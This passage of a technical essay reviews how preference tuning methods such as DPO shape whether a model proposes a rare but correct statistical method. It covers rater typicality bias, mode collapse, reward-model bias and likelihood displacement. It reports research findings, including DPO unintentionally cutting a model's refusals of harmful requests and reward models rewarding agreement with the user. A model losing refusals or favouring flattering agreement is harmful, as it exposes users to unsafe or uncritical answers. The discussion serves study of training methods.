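| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
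| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

Most of DPO's improvement on Reddit carried over to news, since it added 30 points to the win rate on Reddit and 22 on news. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods such as DPO transfer poorly, because DPO's win rate is 32 points lower on news than on Reddit, but the gap was already 24 points after SFT. DPO also did about as well on news as the two reinforcement-learning methods. Those methods have smaller or reversed gaps mainly because they did much worse on Reddit.

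The other results provide less evidence about transfer because DPO had little effect even in the domain it was trained on. With OLMo-3-7B, DPO on Reddit posts changed the win rates for summaries by less than three points in either domain. On the forum questions, Llama's win rate stayed near 60% in both domains with or without DPO.

In one of the cooking answers, a model tuned on the engineering forum was asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey flavour it, and it explained how they stop the fat from burning, smoking and starting a fire. Karouzos and colleagues describe such answers as engineering-style reasoning that automated judges often accept as helpful. A habit learned in one domain had spread to another where it fits less well, and this hardly showed in the main measure of success. Judging answers only on helpfulness could likewise miss R spreading to analysts who don't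 need it.

Training on material from the new domain helped most. The researchers had the larger Llama-3.3-70B write summaries of the news articles and treated these as preferred over the original summaries. After SFT and DPO on this material, the smaller model's win rate on news rose to 78.5%. Training on a tenth of the material gave 77.1%, but that is still almost 29,000 examples, far more than a specialist could write. The model's summaries of any one article also became nearly identical in meaning, a problem known as mode collapse.

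For summaries, the ideal gap between domains is zero. But we want the model to prefer R in new studies with few clusters and not in studies with many, so a large gap between those two groups would be a success. Karouzos and colleagues tested changes of topic and style, not the choice of method. Their results therefore give some hope that a preference for R would carry over to new fields, such as medicine or finance, but don't show whether the model would limit it to studies with few clusters.

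### Pairs in which only the deciding fact changes

The most direct way to teach the condition is to change only the deciding fact. The specialist writes two questions that are identical except that one is about eight schools and the other is about eight hundred similar schools. Both come with the same two answers. R's answer is preferred for eight schools, and C's is preferred for eight hundred.

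The DPO loss shows why this works better than 100 pairs about few clusters. At the start, R has no lead over C in DPO's terms on either prompt, and the two losses total 1.39. If R gains a lead of 1 on both prompts, the loss falls to 0.31 with eight schools but rises to 1.31 with eight hundred, totaling 1.63. If R gains 1 with eight schools and loses 1 with eight hundred, the total is 0.63. No uniform shift can bring the total below 1.39. But if all the pairs are about few clusters, a uniform shift lowers the loss just as well as a conditional one.

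The best evidence for such pairs comes from models that read images as well as text. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs about images. When they repeated the training without the images, the model did about as well on a test of questions about images. Evidently DPO had taught the model which answers sound better in general, largely regardless of the image. Wang and colleagues call this an unconditional preference. A model that proposes R regardless of the number of schools would have learned the same kind of preference.

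Their remedy adds pairs that keep the question and the answer the same and change only the image, replacing the original with a random crop that has less of the relevant information. In the running example, the corresponding loss for an answer y that recommends R would be

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y | eight) / πref(y | eight)) − log(π(y | eight hundred) / πref(y | eight hundred))])

A uniform shift from 2% to 50% multiplies R's probability by 25 on both prompts. If y's probability changes by the same factor, the bracket is zero and the loss stays at 0.69. The conditional shift multiplies R's probability by 30 on one prompt and 2.5 on the other, so the bracket becomes the logarithm of 30/2.5, or 2.48. With a beta of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.58.

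The results were good for Bunny and weaker for the larger LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The scores in the table run from 0 to 6, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers that describe things the image doesn't show.

| Training | Bunny score | Bunny hallucination rate | LLaVA score | LLaVA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 2.11 | 58% | 2.19 | 57% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 2.14 | 65% |
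| mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 2.39 | 54% |

The new pairs may not account for all of the improvement, because mDPO also adds a term that keeps the preferred answer from becoming less probable. Later work, such as *MCM-DPO* (2025), also builds preference pairs on images because comparing only answers neglects the images.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the approach could help wherever a prompt has several parts and DPO might ignore one. The number of schools is such a part, but it is only a word or two in text that the model processes anyway, so the model may be less likely to ignore it than to ignore an image. The problem could therefore be milder for the analyst's question, and the benefit of the new pairs smaller. Trying the pairs takes little work, since the specialist only has to edit a prompt and reverse her verdict. Researchers also use edited examples of this kind to train reward models.

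If every pair changes only the number of schools, from eight to eight hundred, the model may learn a cutoff somewhere in between, and no fixed cutoff is safe. Some pairs should therefore keep the number at, say, fifty, and change whether the schools are similar in size or one of them has half of all the pupils. Others should change a fact that doesn't matter, such as the subject of the exam, and keep the verdict the same.

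## Whether raters recognise a rare method as right

A specialist who writes one preference pair about a study of eight schools and another about a study of eight hundred knows which answer is right in each. A larger project would leave the judging to other people or to a language model. These judges may prefer the answer recommending cluster-robust standard errors (C) even where the wild cluster bootstrap (R) is right. When beta is small, even a mild preference for C is enough to make the tuned model almost never recommend R.

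### Four reasons for rejecting a correct answer

Typicality bias is the tendency to prefer familiar text when two answers are equally correct. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it to well-known findings in psychology that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge statements as truer when they are easy to process.

A rater may also choose C because she doesn't know that it goes wrong with few clusters, and so can't tell which answer is right. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that a forced choice can hide this uncertainty and recommends offering raters an option such as "cannot judge". Without that option, a rater who doesn't know may well pick the answer that sounds familiar, so typicality bias has more effect on her choice.

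An answer recommending R has to explain the resampling. Some raters dislike long or complicated answers, but many favour longer ones, so the explanation could lower or raise the answer's rating.

Finally, a rater who knows both methods may prefer C because the analyst's colleagues can check it more easily. That caution can be reasonable, and the specialist might agree with it. Familiarity is also a useful clue for someone who can't check an answer, because unusual text is often worse. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which raising the temperature made text more incoherent but only slightly more novel.

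A vote for C looks the same in all four cases, but different things should change it:

| Reason for choosing C | What should change the rater's choice |
|---|---|
| Typicality bias | Repeated exposure to R, without any new information about it |
| Ignorance | A short explanation of why C fails with few clusters |
| Dislike of length or complication | An answer that recommends R in two sentences and one line of code |
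| Caution | A simulation showing that R works on data like the analyst's |

### How typicality bias strengthens the default

Zhang and colleagues model a biased rater's score as

s(y) = true value of y + w × log πref(y | x)

where w is the weight of the bias. The reference model's probability stands in for familiarity, because pretraining makes common text probable. There is also a noise term, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels out. Putting this score into the closed-form optimum gives

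π*(y | x) ∝ πref(y | x)^(1 + w/β) × exp(true value of y / β)

The bias raises the exponent above 1, its value in the original formula, which makes common answers more likely and rare ones less likely when they are equally good.

Suppose that R and C are equally good and that w equals beta, so the exponent is 2. If each method is treated as a single answer, tuning lowers the odds of R against C from 1:48.5 to about 1:2,350. The natural logarithm of 48.5 is 3.88, so with a w of 0.1, familiarity gives C a lead of 0.39 points and only 40% of raters choose R. Tuning with a beta of 0.1 amplifies that split into a further 48.5-fold drop in R's odds.

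In the analyst's case, R is better than C, and a large enough lead can outweigh the bias. To become as likely as C, R needs a true lead of (β + w) × 3.88 points. With β at 0.1, that is 0.39 points without the bias and 0.78 points with w at 0.1. Lowering β towards zero still leaves a required lead of w × 3.88 points. If the bias is strong enough that most raters choose C, no value of β will make the model usually propose R.

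Treating a method as a single answer may understate the problem. An exponent of 2 squares the probability of each text, which favours methods whose answers are nearly identical. If C's answers follow one template and R's vary, R loses even more probability.

### The evidence from HelpSteer

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. They used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how strongly an answer's average log-probability per token predicted which answer in a pair got the higher helpfulness rating.

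The estimate of w was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Both were base models, which have had no training after pretraining. An answer's chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in predictability went from one standard deviation below average to one above. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates of w were 0.46 and 0.49.

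They also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference sets and checked how often the preferred answer was the more probable one. Across five base models, it was more probable in 51.6 to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers couldn't match these answers on correctness, and better answers may simply be more probable. One of the four sets, UltraFeedback, has labels from GPT-4, so its results are little evidence of what people prefer.

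HelpSteer is fairly good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but some of that preference may be justified. A clearly written answer can be both more predictable and more helpful than a muddled one that is equally correct. Two answers with the same correctness rating may also differ in ways the rating was too coarse to record.

Zhang and colleagues estimated w at 0.57 from log-probabilities per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so their estimate can't be put straight into the exponent for the running example. Doing so with a beta of 0.1 would give an exponent of 6.7, and R would appear in about one answer in 200 billion even if it were as good as C.

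If 0.57 applied to the whole gap of 3.88 between the methods, familiarity alone would lead 90% of raters to choose C. If the gap were averaged over a 200-token answer, it would be 0.019 per token, and only 50.3% would choose C. The pairs also came from general requests, in which answers differ in wording, tone and layout as well as content. A rater might like conventional prose and have no objection to an unusual statistical test. Estimating w for methods would require answers that use different methods but are equally well written and give equally correct advice.

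### Where models lose their diversity

Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality bias is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, put more weight on the training data, including the data for SFT, which involves no comparisons.

The researchers followed Olmo 3, a family of open models with seven billion parameters, through three training routes from the same base model. Think and Instruct go through SFT, DPO and verifiable-reward training, while RL-Zero applies verifiable-reward training directly to the base model. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

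Zhang and colleagues had made a similar comparison of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models by having them continue poems. The table gives the losses in diversity as shares of the base model's.

| Model | Tasks | Lost in SFT | Lost in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Poems | 54% | 22% |
| Olmo 3 Think | 15 tasks | 62% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 15 tasks | 38% | 23% |

In all three cases, SFT accounts for more of the loss than DPO. Raters who prefer familiar answers can't have directly caused the loss in SFT. They may have contributed indirectly, since other language models wrote much of Olmo 3's SFT data and may have picked up the bias in their own training, but this is a guess. Human taste doesn't fully explain the loss in DPO either, because GPT models judged some of Instruct's preference pairs.

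Karouzos and colleagues suspect that narrow SFT data caused the loss of diversity. Think's SFT answers came from two related models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT and restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The researchers compared finished models and didn't vary the data, so other differences between the training routes could have contributed.

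The stage at which diversity falls also seems to depend on the model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. This fits the argument by Karouzos and colleagues that DPO has little left to remove once SFT has narrowed the outputs.

Some of the diversity that training removes consists of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues compared the diversity of all answers with the diversity of the correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, 38% on another, 57 to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements. So training often reduces diversity among correct answers, but how much depends on the task.

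The narrowing does harm when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers gave worse results than taking a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconceptions. A model that has converged on C would likewise give the analyst with eight schools the same wrong advice however often she asked.

Replacing raters with an automatic check doesn't prevent this either. On a set of school mathematics problems, verifiable-reward training reduced Instruct's diversity by 37% of the base model's level. RL-Zero kept an average of 93% of the base model's diversity across all tasks, but its models solved only 50 to 61% of the school problems, while Think solved 93%.

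These results are evidence against typicality bias as the main cause of mode collapse in general. They don't refute the HelpSteer result, and a preference for familiar answers could still undo the intended correction in a project on R. But unbiased raters wouldn't by themselves restore what SFT had removed. If SFT has cut R from 10% to 2%, preference tuning starts from 2%.

### Reward models that exaggerate raters' habits

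In RLHF, the reward model can add its own errors to the raters' errors. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined five features that reward models may overweight: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness.

For each feature, the researchers took answers to 100 questions and had a language model rewrite them to add more of that feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Because rewriting also causes other changes, they had the model rewrite the result again to remove the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers checked whether four reward models agreed with the majority.

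On average, the reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of the comparisons, and in more than half of those about jargon and vagueness. That rate is high, given that random choices would conflict in about 50%. It measures disagreement rather than error, because a majority of three people can also be wrong, particularly about a technical answer.

The reward models seem to have exaggerated patterns in their training data. In training pairs where only one answer used jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, and the figure for list formatting was 65.5%. In the rewritten pairs, the correlation between a feature and preference, averaged across the five features, was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

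To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterfactual pairs to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and still labelled it as rejected. A model trained on such pairs learns that adding jargon to a bad answer doesn't make it good. The average conflict rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

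The improvement was uneven. The conflict rate fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The reward models' preference for these two features had been no stronger than people's, so the new pairs overcorrected.

Typicality was not among the five features, but the same approach could work for it. The specialist would take a pair in which R is right and have a model rewrite the rejected answer, which recommends C, in the smooth style of a popular tutorial. She would still label the rewritten answer as rejected. She would also need pairs in which C is right and the smooth answer is preferred, or the reward model might learn to penalise good writing.

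A reward model that favours technical terms might prefer R because "wild cluster bootstrap" sounds like jargon, even for the analyst with eight hundred schools. Training the reward model to reject jargon could then also remove R where it is right. A project that makes this correction should therefore check the choice of method again afterwards.

### Specialist and lay raters

If raters know too little to recognise a rare method as right, the obvious remedy is to hire specialists. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with experts on how well messages expressed empathy. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.1 to 0.63 with a median of 0.33, and the crowd workers gave higher ratings. One explanation in the study is that the crowd workers replaced a complex judgement with a simpler one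 about how the message felt. Raters who can't follow the statistics might similarly judge an answer by whether it sounds competent.

Specialists also disagree with each other. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts graded answers to law exams, and their average agreement was 0.49 on the same kind of scale. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement among experts on subjective questions can be meaningful and shouldn't be treated as noise. For example, statisticians might disagree about R because they differ over how unequal clusters can be before C becomes unsafe. A majority vote would hide that reason, so it is worth asking raters to explain their choices.

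The kind of expertise matters too. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts revisited 20 questions on which they and a model had strongly disagreed about the quality of answers. They saw the model's reasoning, where available, and could keep or change their verdicts. Experts whose knowledge matched the question less closely adopted the model's verdict more often. The experiment was small, and changing one's mind after a good explanation is sensible, but a general economist might give up a correct vote for R after reading a fluent argument for C.

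Expert raters are expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) paid experts $250 an hour, while Bharadwaj and colleagues paid most of their raters about $15. If a pair takes ten minutes, 100 pairs cost about $4,200 at the higher rate, or $12,500 with three experts per pair. That is affordable for a small set but prohibitive for tens of thousands of pairs. *Multimodal RewardBench* also found that experts agreed more when told to concentrate on major errors and omissions. For the analyst's question, that instruction would focus experts on whether the test works with eight schools rather than on how the answer reads.

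### AI judges and unfamiliar correct answers

A language model can judge thousands of pairs cheaply and can probably identify the wild cluster bootstrap, but it may also prefer familiar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* describes work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models that seem to favour their own writing are favouring text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. It also reports that training after pretraining makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. If so, using a less heavily tuned model as the judge wouldn't help much.

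AI judges can also show bandwagon bias, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) defines as favouring what most people believe, whether or not it is correct. The paper cites a test of six biases, including this one, that found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. Such tests usually tell the judge what most people think, so they don't show whether it favours a method merely because that method is common in its training data.

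*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that a judge gave more consistent verdicts when it reasoned before answering. This held for every bias tested, including bandwagon bias. On one set of difficult chat questions, consistency improved by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the bias. More consistent verdicts are not necessarily more correct, though, since a judge that always chose the same option would be perfectly consistent.

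AI judges may also be least reliable where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), an AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.31 with people's average ratings overall, but only 0.10 in one group of answers chosen because raters disagreed about them. Some of this drop may arise because answers that divide raters tend to have similar averages, which leaves less variation to predict. The paper's questions also had many acceptable answers, whereas one answer to the analyst's question is better.

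These studies test empathy, law, general chat and other tasks, but none tests whether a judge recognises when a rare method is right. A project could test this before collecting preferences. The specialist could prepare 40 pairs, half with few clusters and half with many similar ones, and use simulations to confirm which method works better in each. A judge who picks C in nearly all 40 pairs is following the default, even though the same habit would give 90% accuracy on typical requests.

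### Asking for several answers at once

Users can also work around a model's narrow defaults without further training. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose, the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. When the user requests one joke, the model gives the most typical joke, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes is a distribution, which can resemble what the model learned in pretraining.

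In one test that supports this quite directly, Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for US states with probabilities, and its average probabilities over ten trials were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text. When asked for a single state, models kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. On poems, Tulu 3 after DPO had a diversity score of 10.8 with ordinary prompts and about 30 with verbalized sampling, compared with 45.4 for the base model.

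Much of the benefit comes from asking for a list. Zhang and colleagues report these average diversity scores across models:

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found even less advantage in the probabilities. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of all distinct answers and divides by the highest total possible for that number of answers. They asked two models to list all the answers they could think of, with or without probabilities. With 100 answers per question, the coverage was:

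| Model | Questions | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Simple | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | Simple | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 8B | Open-ended | 16.2% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o | Open-ended | 16.5% | 13.1% |

They also tried a prompt closer to the original. With that wording, adding probabilities helped in all four cases, though often only slightly. The plain request for a list still had the highest coverage. The two studies measure different things, since coverage depends on how many good answers are found, while Zhang and colleagues scored how much the answers differ from each other. For an analyst who wants to see the alternatives to C, a plain list is probably enough.

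Liu and colleagues found that answers were better on average when the model gave one at a time, and that answers got worse further down a list. Neither kind of list shows the analyst which method to choose, since even a perfect copy of the pretraining distribution only reflects how common each method is. She can ask the model to rank the methods for her data, but she still has to tell it how many schools there are.

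## Methods the model almost never proposes

A rater can choose the wild cluster bootstrap (R) only if one of the answers uses it. At a probability of 2%, R appears often enough for her to have chances to choose it. Other methods appear in one answer in a million, or never. How training can help with these methods depends on whether the model can carry them out at all.

### Naming the method and checking the work

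Suppose a model never proposes the wild cluster bootstrap in 1,000 answers to analysts with few clusters. The probability that it proposes the method could still be as high as 0.3%, and it might be able to apply the method well. To test whether it can, a developer can name the method in the prompt ("test the programme's effect with the wild cluster bootstrap") and check the work over 20 or so attempts.

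Code that runs can still implement the method incorrectly. For example, a program might flip the sign of each pupil's residual separately instead of flipping all of a school's residuals together. It would still print a p-value, but the artificial data would lose the dependence within schools. A specialist can spot this error by reading the code, or a developer can test the code on simulated data where the true effect is zero.

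| Case | R when the prompt doesn't name it | R when the prompt names it | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom chosen | Correct, in a few percent of answers | Correct | Make R more probable where it fits |
| Used only on request | Almost never appears | Correct | Put answers that use R into the training data, then make them more probable |
| Not mastered | Almost never appears, or is faulty | Faulty | Teach the method with explanations and worked examples |

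If a model uses the rare method (R) only when asked, the developer can have it write the missing answers. The developer names R in the prompt, keeps the answers that pass the check, deletes the instruction from the prompt, and pairs each answer with the model's usual one, which recommends cluster-robust standard errors (C). Models may also use some programming languages only when prompted. None of the models that Twist and colleagues tested used Rust by default, but GPT-4o-mini often used it for parallel processing when the prompt asked it to rank languages first. The researchers didn't compare that code with alternatives.

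The cases overlap. A model might fail when the prompt only names the method but succeed when it lists the four steps, or it might apply R correctly in 30% of attempts. Such a model needs training to carry out R reliably as well as training to propose it more often.

### The loss at which a ranking reverses

Even when the model can write a correct answer using R, DPO may struggle to make that answer more probable than the one it should replace. Let c be the reference model's lead for the rejected text, its log-probability minus that of the preferred text. To draw level, the preferred text must gain c on the rejected one. The bracket in the DPO loss measures exactly this gain, so Chen and colleagues prove that the ranking is right if and only if

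loss for the pair ≤ −log σ(β × c)

The loss starts at 0.693, and this is how far it has to fall:

| Lead of the rejected text (c) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.88 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.0067 | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.000045 | about 10⁻²² |

As a method, C leads R by 3.88, the logarithm of 48.5. Leads between individual texts can be much larger, because small differences add up over many tokens. If the model's own answer and the specialist's answer each have 200 tokens, with typical token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 respectively, the lead c is about 58.

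The training signal from a pair weakens as its loss falls. With a beta of 0.1, the signal's strength is 0.5 at the start and only 0.0067 by the time a gap of 50 has closed. Even perfect training wouldn't always close that gap. By the odds formula, if 80% of raters prefer the specialist's text, it should gain 13.9 on its rival and then stop. It would gain 50 only if 99.3% of raters preferred it.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of tuned models, which is the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred text at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the models they examined, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common preference sets. On one set that recorded several raters' votes, four models scored 40 to 42%, or 53 to 54% after an adjustment for length. Perfect training would have given them scores 19 to 59 percentage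 points higher. The scores below 50% are probably due partly to length, since preferred texts are usually longer and every extra token lowers a text's probability.

The researchers also tracked how rankings changed while they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a public set of conversations. When the loss on held-out data was at its lowest, where a developer would normally stop, training had corrected less than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margin in pairs that were already ranked correctly. These were training pairs, so the failure had nothing to do with new prompts. The models are old and the experiment used only one data set, but the threshold follows mathematically from the DPO loss and holds for any model.

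### Why a method can spread without any reversal

The threshold concerns two particular texts, but any good answer that uses R would serve the analyst. Suppose the specialist's text starts with a log-probability 50 below that of the model's usual answer, and training makes every text using R 48.5 times as probable relative to every text using C. R and C are now equally common, so about half of the analysts get R. But the specialist's text is still 46 below the usual answer. The loss for the pair has fallen only to 0.52, and its ranking accuracy is still zero.

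This depends on the effect of one text carrying over to others that use the same method, as Huang and colleagues found for small updates on mathematics problems. But a model might instead memorise the specialist's text until it ranks the pair correctly, and still recommend C in its own words.

Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in their DPO run with Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4 chose the tuned model's answers more and more often, though few rankings had changed. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the answers got worse. A developer who trained until the model's rankings of the specialist's pairs reversed could therefore end up with a worse model.

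### When the preferred answer loses probability

Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO made both the preferred and the rejected answers less probable in Pythia-1.4B. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred answers become less probable on average while the loss improves. The displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, such as other texts recommending R, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

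According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a small DPO step raises an answer's probability when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance the model currently implies. The model implies 50% for every pair at the start, so by that rule an answer that 80% of raters prefer should become more likely. It may not, because a network represents different answers with shared internal features, and a change meant for one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

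Razin and colleagues show that DPO can make the preferred response less likely even when training on a single prompt with a single pair of responses. The prompt asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and the tokens that gained probability included "Yes", the opposite answer. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as "yes".

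A model picks a token by turning the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and comparing it with a similar list for each possible token. In their explanation, DPO on a single pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list, so whatever the two lists have in common cancels out.

In a made-up example, each token is represented by one number, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. The direction from "Never" to "No" is 1 − 2 = −1. A step of size 1 in that direction changes each token's score by −1 times its number, so "Yes" gains 1, "No" loses 1 and "Never" loses 2. The loss improves because it depends only on the score of "No" relative to "Never", but "Yes" gains more than either of them.

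Something similar could happen between statistical methods. Answers recommending R and C both explain clustering. If that shared explanation cancels out in training, the remaining difference might be roughly "resample the data", and a bootstrap that ignores schools could gain more probability than R. Nobody has tested this, and an evaluation that counts only R and C would miss it.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, called CHES:

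CHES = H(w) · H(l) − H(w) · H(w)

Here H(w) is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred answer, H(l) is the same sum for the rejected answer, and the dot multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. A higher score predicts more displacement. The derivation simplifies the network considerably, but the score predicted displacement well in tests. The researchers sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking, and trained models on each group separately. The higher the group's score, the more probability the preferred answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained probability. The number of characters that differ between the answers didn't predict this. A specialist might produce a set of about 512 pairs.

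In the most worrying experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of its own answers, lowered its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training the model to prefer one refusal to another made both less likely and compliant answers more likely. By the same mechanism, a preference dataset with many pairs in which both answers recommend R could make R rarer, even though the preferred answer always recommends R.

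Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores solved the problem and raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the probability of the preferred answer, also prevented the drop but improved refusals less. Training on a more varied set of human-labeled answers from other models avoided displacement too.

This gives the specialist another reason to pair R with C every time and make the difference in advice clear. She should also avoid pairing a short answer recommending R with a long one recommending C, because longer rejected answers tend to raise the unadjusted score. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports a marked fall in the probability of both preferred and rejected answers on test data. Still, DPO has improved many general-purpose models, and Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in such cases.

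### Rare methods lost in distillation

Small models often learn by distillation, imitating the outputs of a larger model. Distillation can remove rare methods before preference tuning begins. If a single token decides between R and C, sampling the larger model at a temperature of 0.5 cuts R from 2% of the training answers to about 0.04%, so a thousand examples would probably contain no instance of R.

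Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that developers should tune the larger model before distilling it. They say a distilled model seldom produces behaviour it lost in distillation, so raters rarely see that behaviour, and the penalty for straying from the reference model discourages its return during tuning.

The difficulty of sampling rare methods is a serious obstacle. The KL penalty matters less than has been suggested, at least when beta is small. With a beta of 0.1, raising the probability of the rare answer R from one in a million to 50% incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln(500,000), or about 1.3 points. If 80% of raters prefer R, its reward is 1.39 points higher than the alternative's, which is enough to offset that penalty. DPO also gives every pair the same initial gradient weight of 0.5, however rare the preferred answer is, contrary to the argument that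 it gives such pairs almost none.

The experiments favour tuning before distillation. In an artificial test, the correct distribution was eight clusters of points on a plane. One model covered six clusters and a distilled model only three or four, and tuning rewarded points near one target cluster. Over 20 runs per setting, tuning first usually gave higher rewards and more consistent results, and longer training didn't make up for distilling first.

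They then tuned either a SmolLM2 language model with 360 million parameters or its distilled version with 135 million. Tuning before distillation again gave higher rewards, with both PPO and DPO. But the larger model may simply have been easier to train, and the target was a model distilled at a low temperature, so this test hardly concerned rare behaviour. Tuning first is still sensible for R, because once tuning has made R the usual answer for eight schools, distillation is likely to preserve it there.

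### Supervised examples before preference tuning

If the method is missing from the model's answers, a developer can first use SFT on worked examples and then collect preferences. The penalty then pulls towards the model after SFT instead of the old default. Suppose SFT raises R from 2% to 20% for analysts with few clusters and leaves C with 79%. With a beta of 1, 80% of raters must then prefer R to C for R to become as likely as C, down from 98% without SFT.

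In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show how much the mixture of SFT examples matters. They invented arithmetic problems in which unfamiliar symbols replace the numbers from 0 to 10. Evaluation problems give a starting value and a list of operations and ask for the result, while inversion problems give the result and ask for the starting value. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order and suits evaluation, while backward reasoning undoes them from the end and suits inversion. Either method can in principle solve both.

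Qwen2.5-1.5B was first trained on 2,048 examples that used forward reasoning, backward reasoning, or a random mixture of the two. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on harder problems, with a reward only for the right answer. The table gives accuracy on new problems of the harder kind.

| Methods in the SFT examples | All problems, before RL | All problems, after RL | Evaluation, after RL | Inversion, after RL |
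|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% | 99.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Both, at random | 47.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 94.1% |

The model that had seen both methods quickly learned to use each where it fits, although nobody had labelled the problems with a method. Models that had seen only one method got better at it, or kept doing it well, but didn't discover the other. This is the closest parallel to R and C in the evidence, and it supports the idea that a model can learn when a method applies. But it is an easier case, because both methods started at about 50%, the wording of each problem shows which kind it is, and an automatic check marked the answers. The result also depended on the training settings. With a learning rate five times as high, three of four runs ended at 51 to 54%, no better than models with a single method.

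SFT can also supply the successes that reinforcement learning lacks. For each answer in a group, GRPO computes

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If every answer to a prompt fails, every advantage is zero, because a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With eight answers per prompt and a check that only R passes, an R probability of 2% leaves 85% of groups without a success. At a probability of one in a million, about one group in 125,000 would contain a success. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially scarce when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model.

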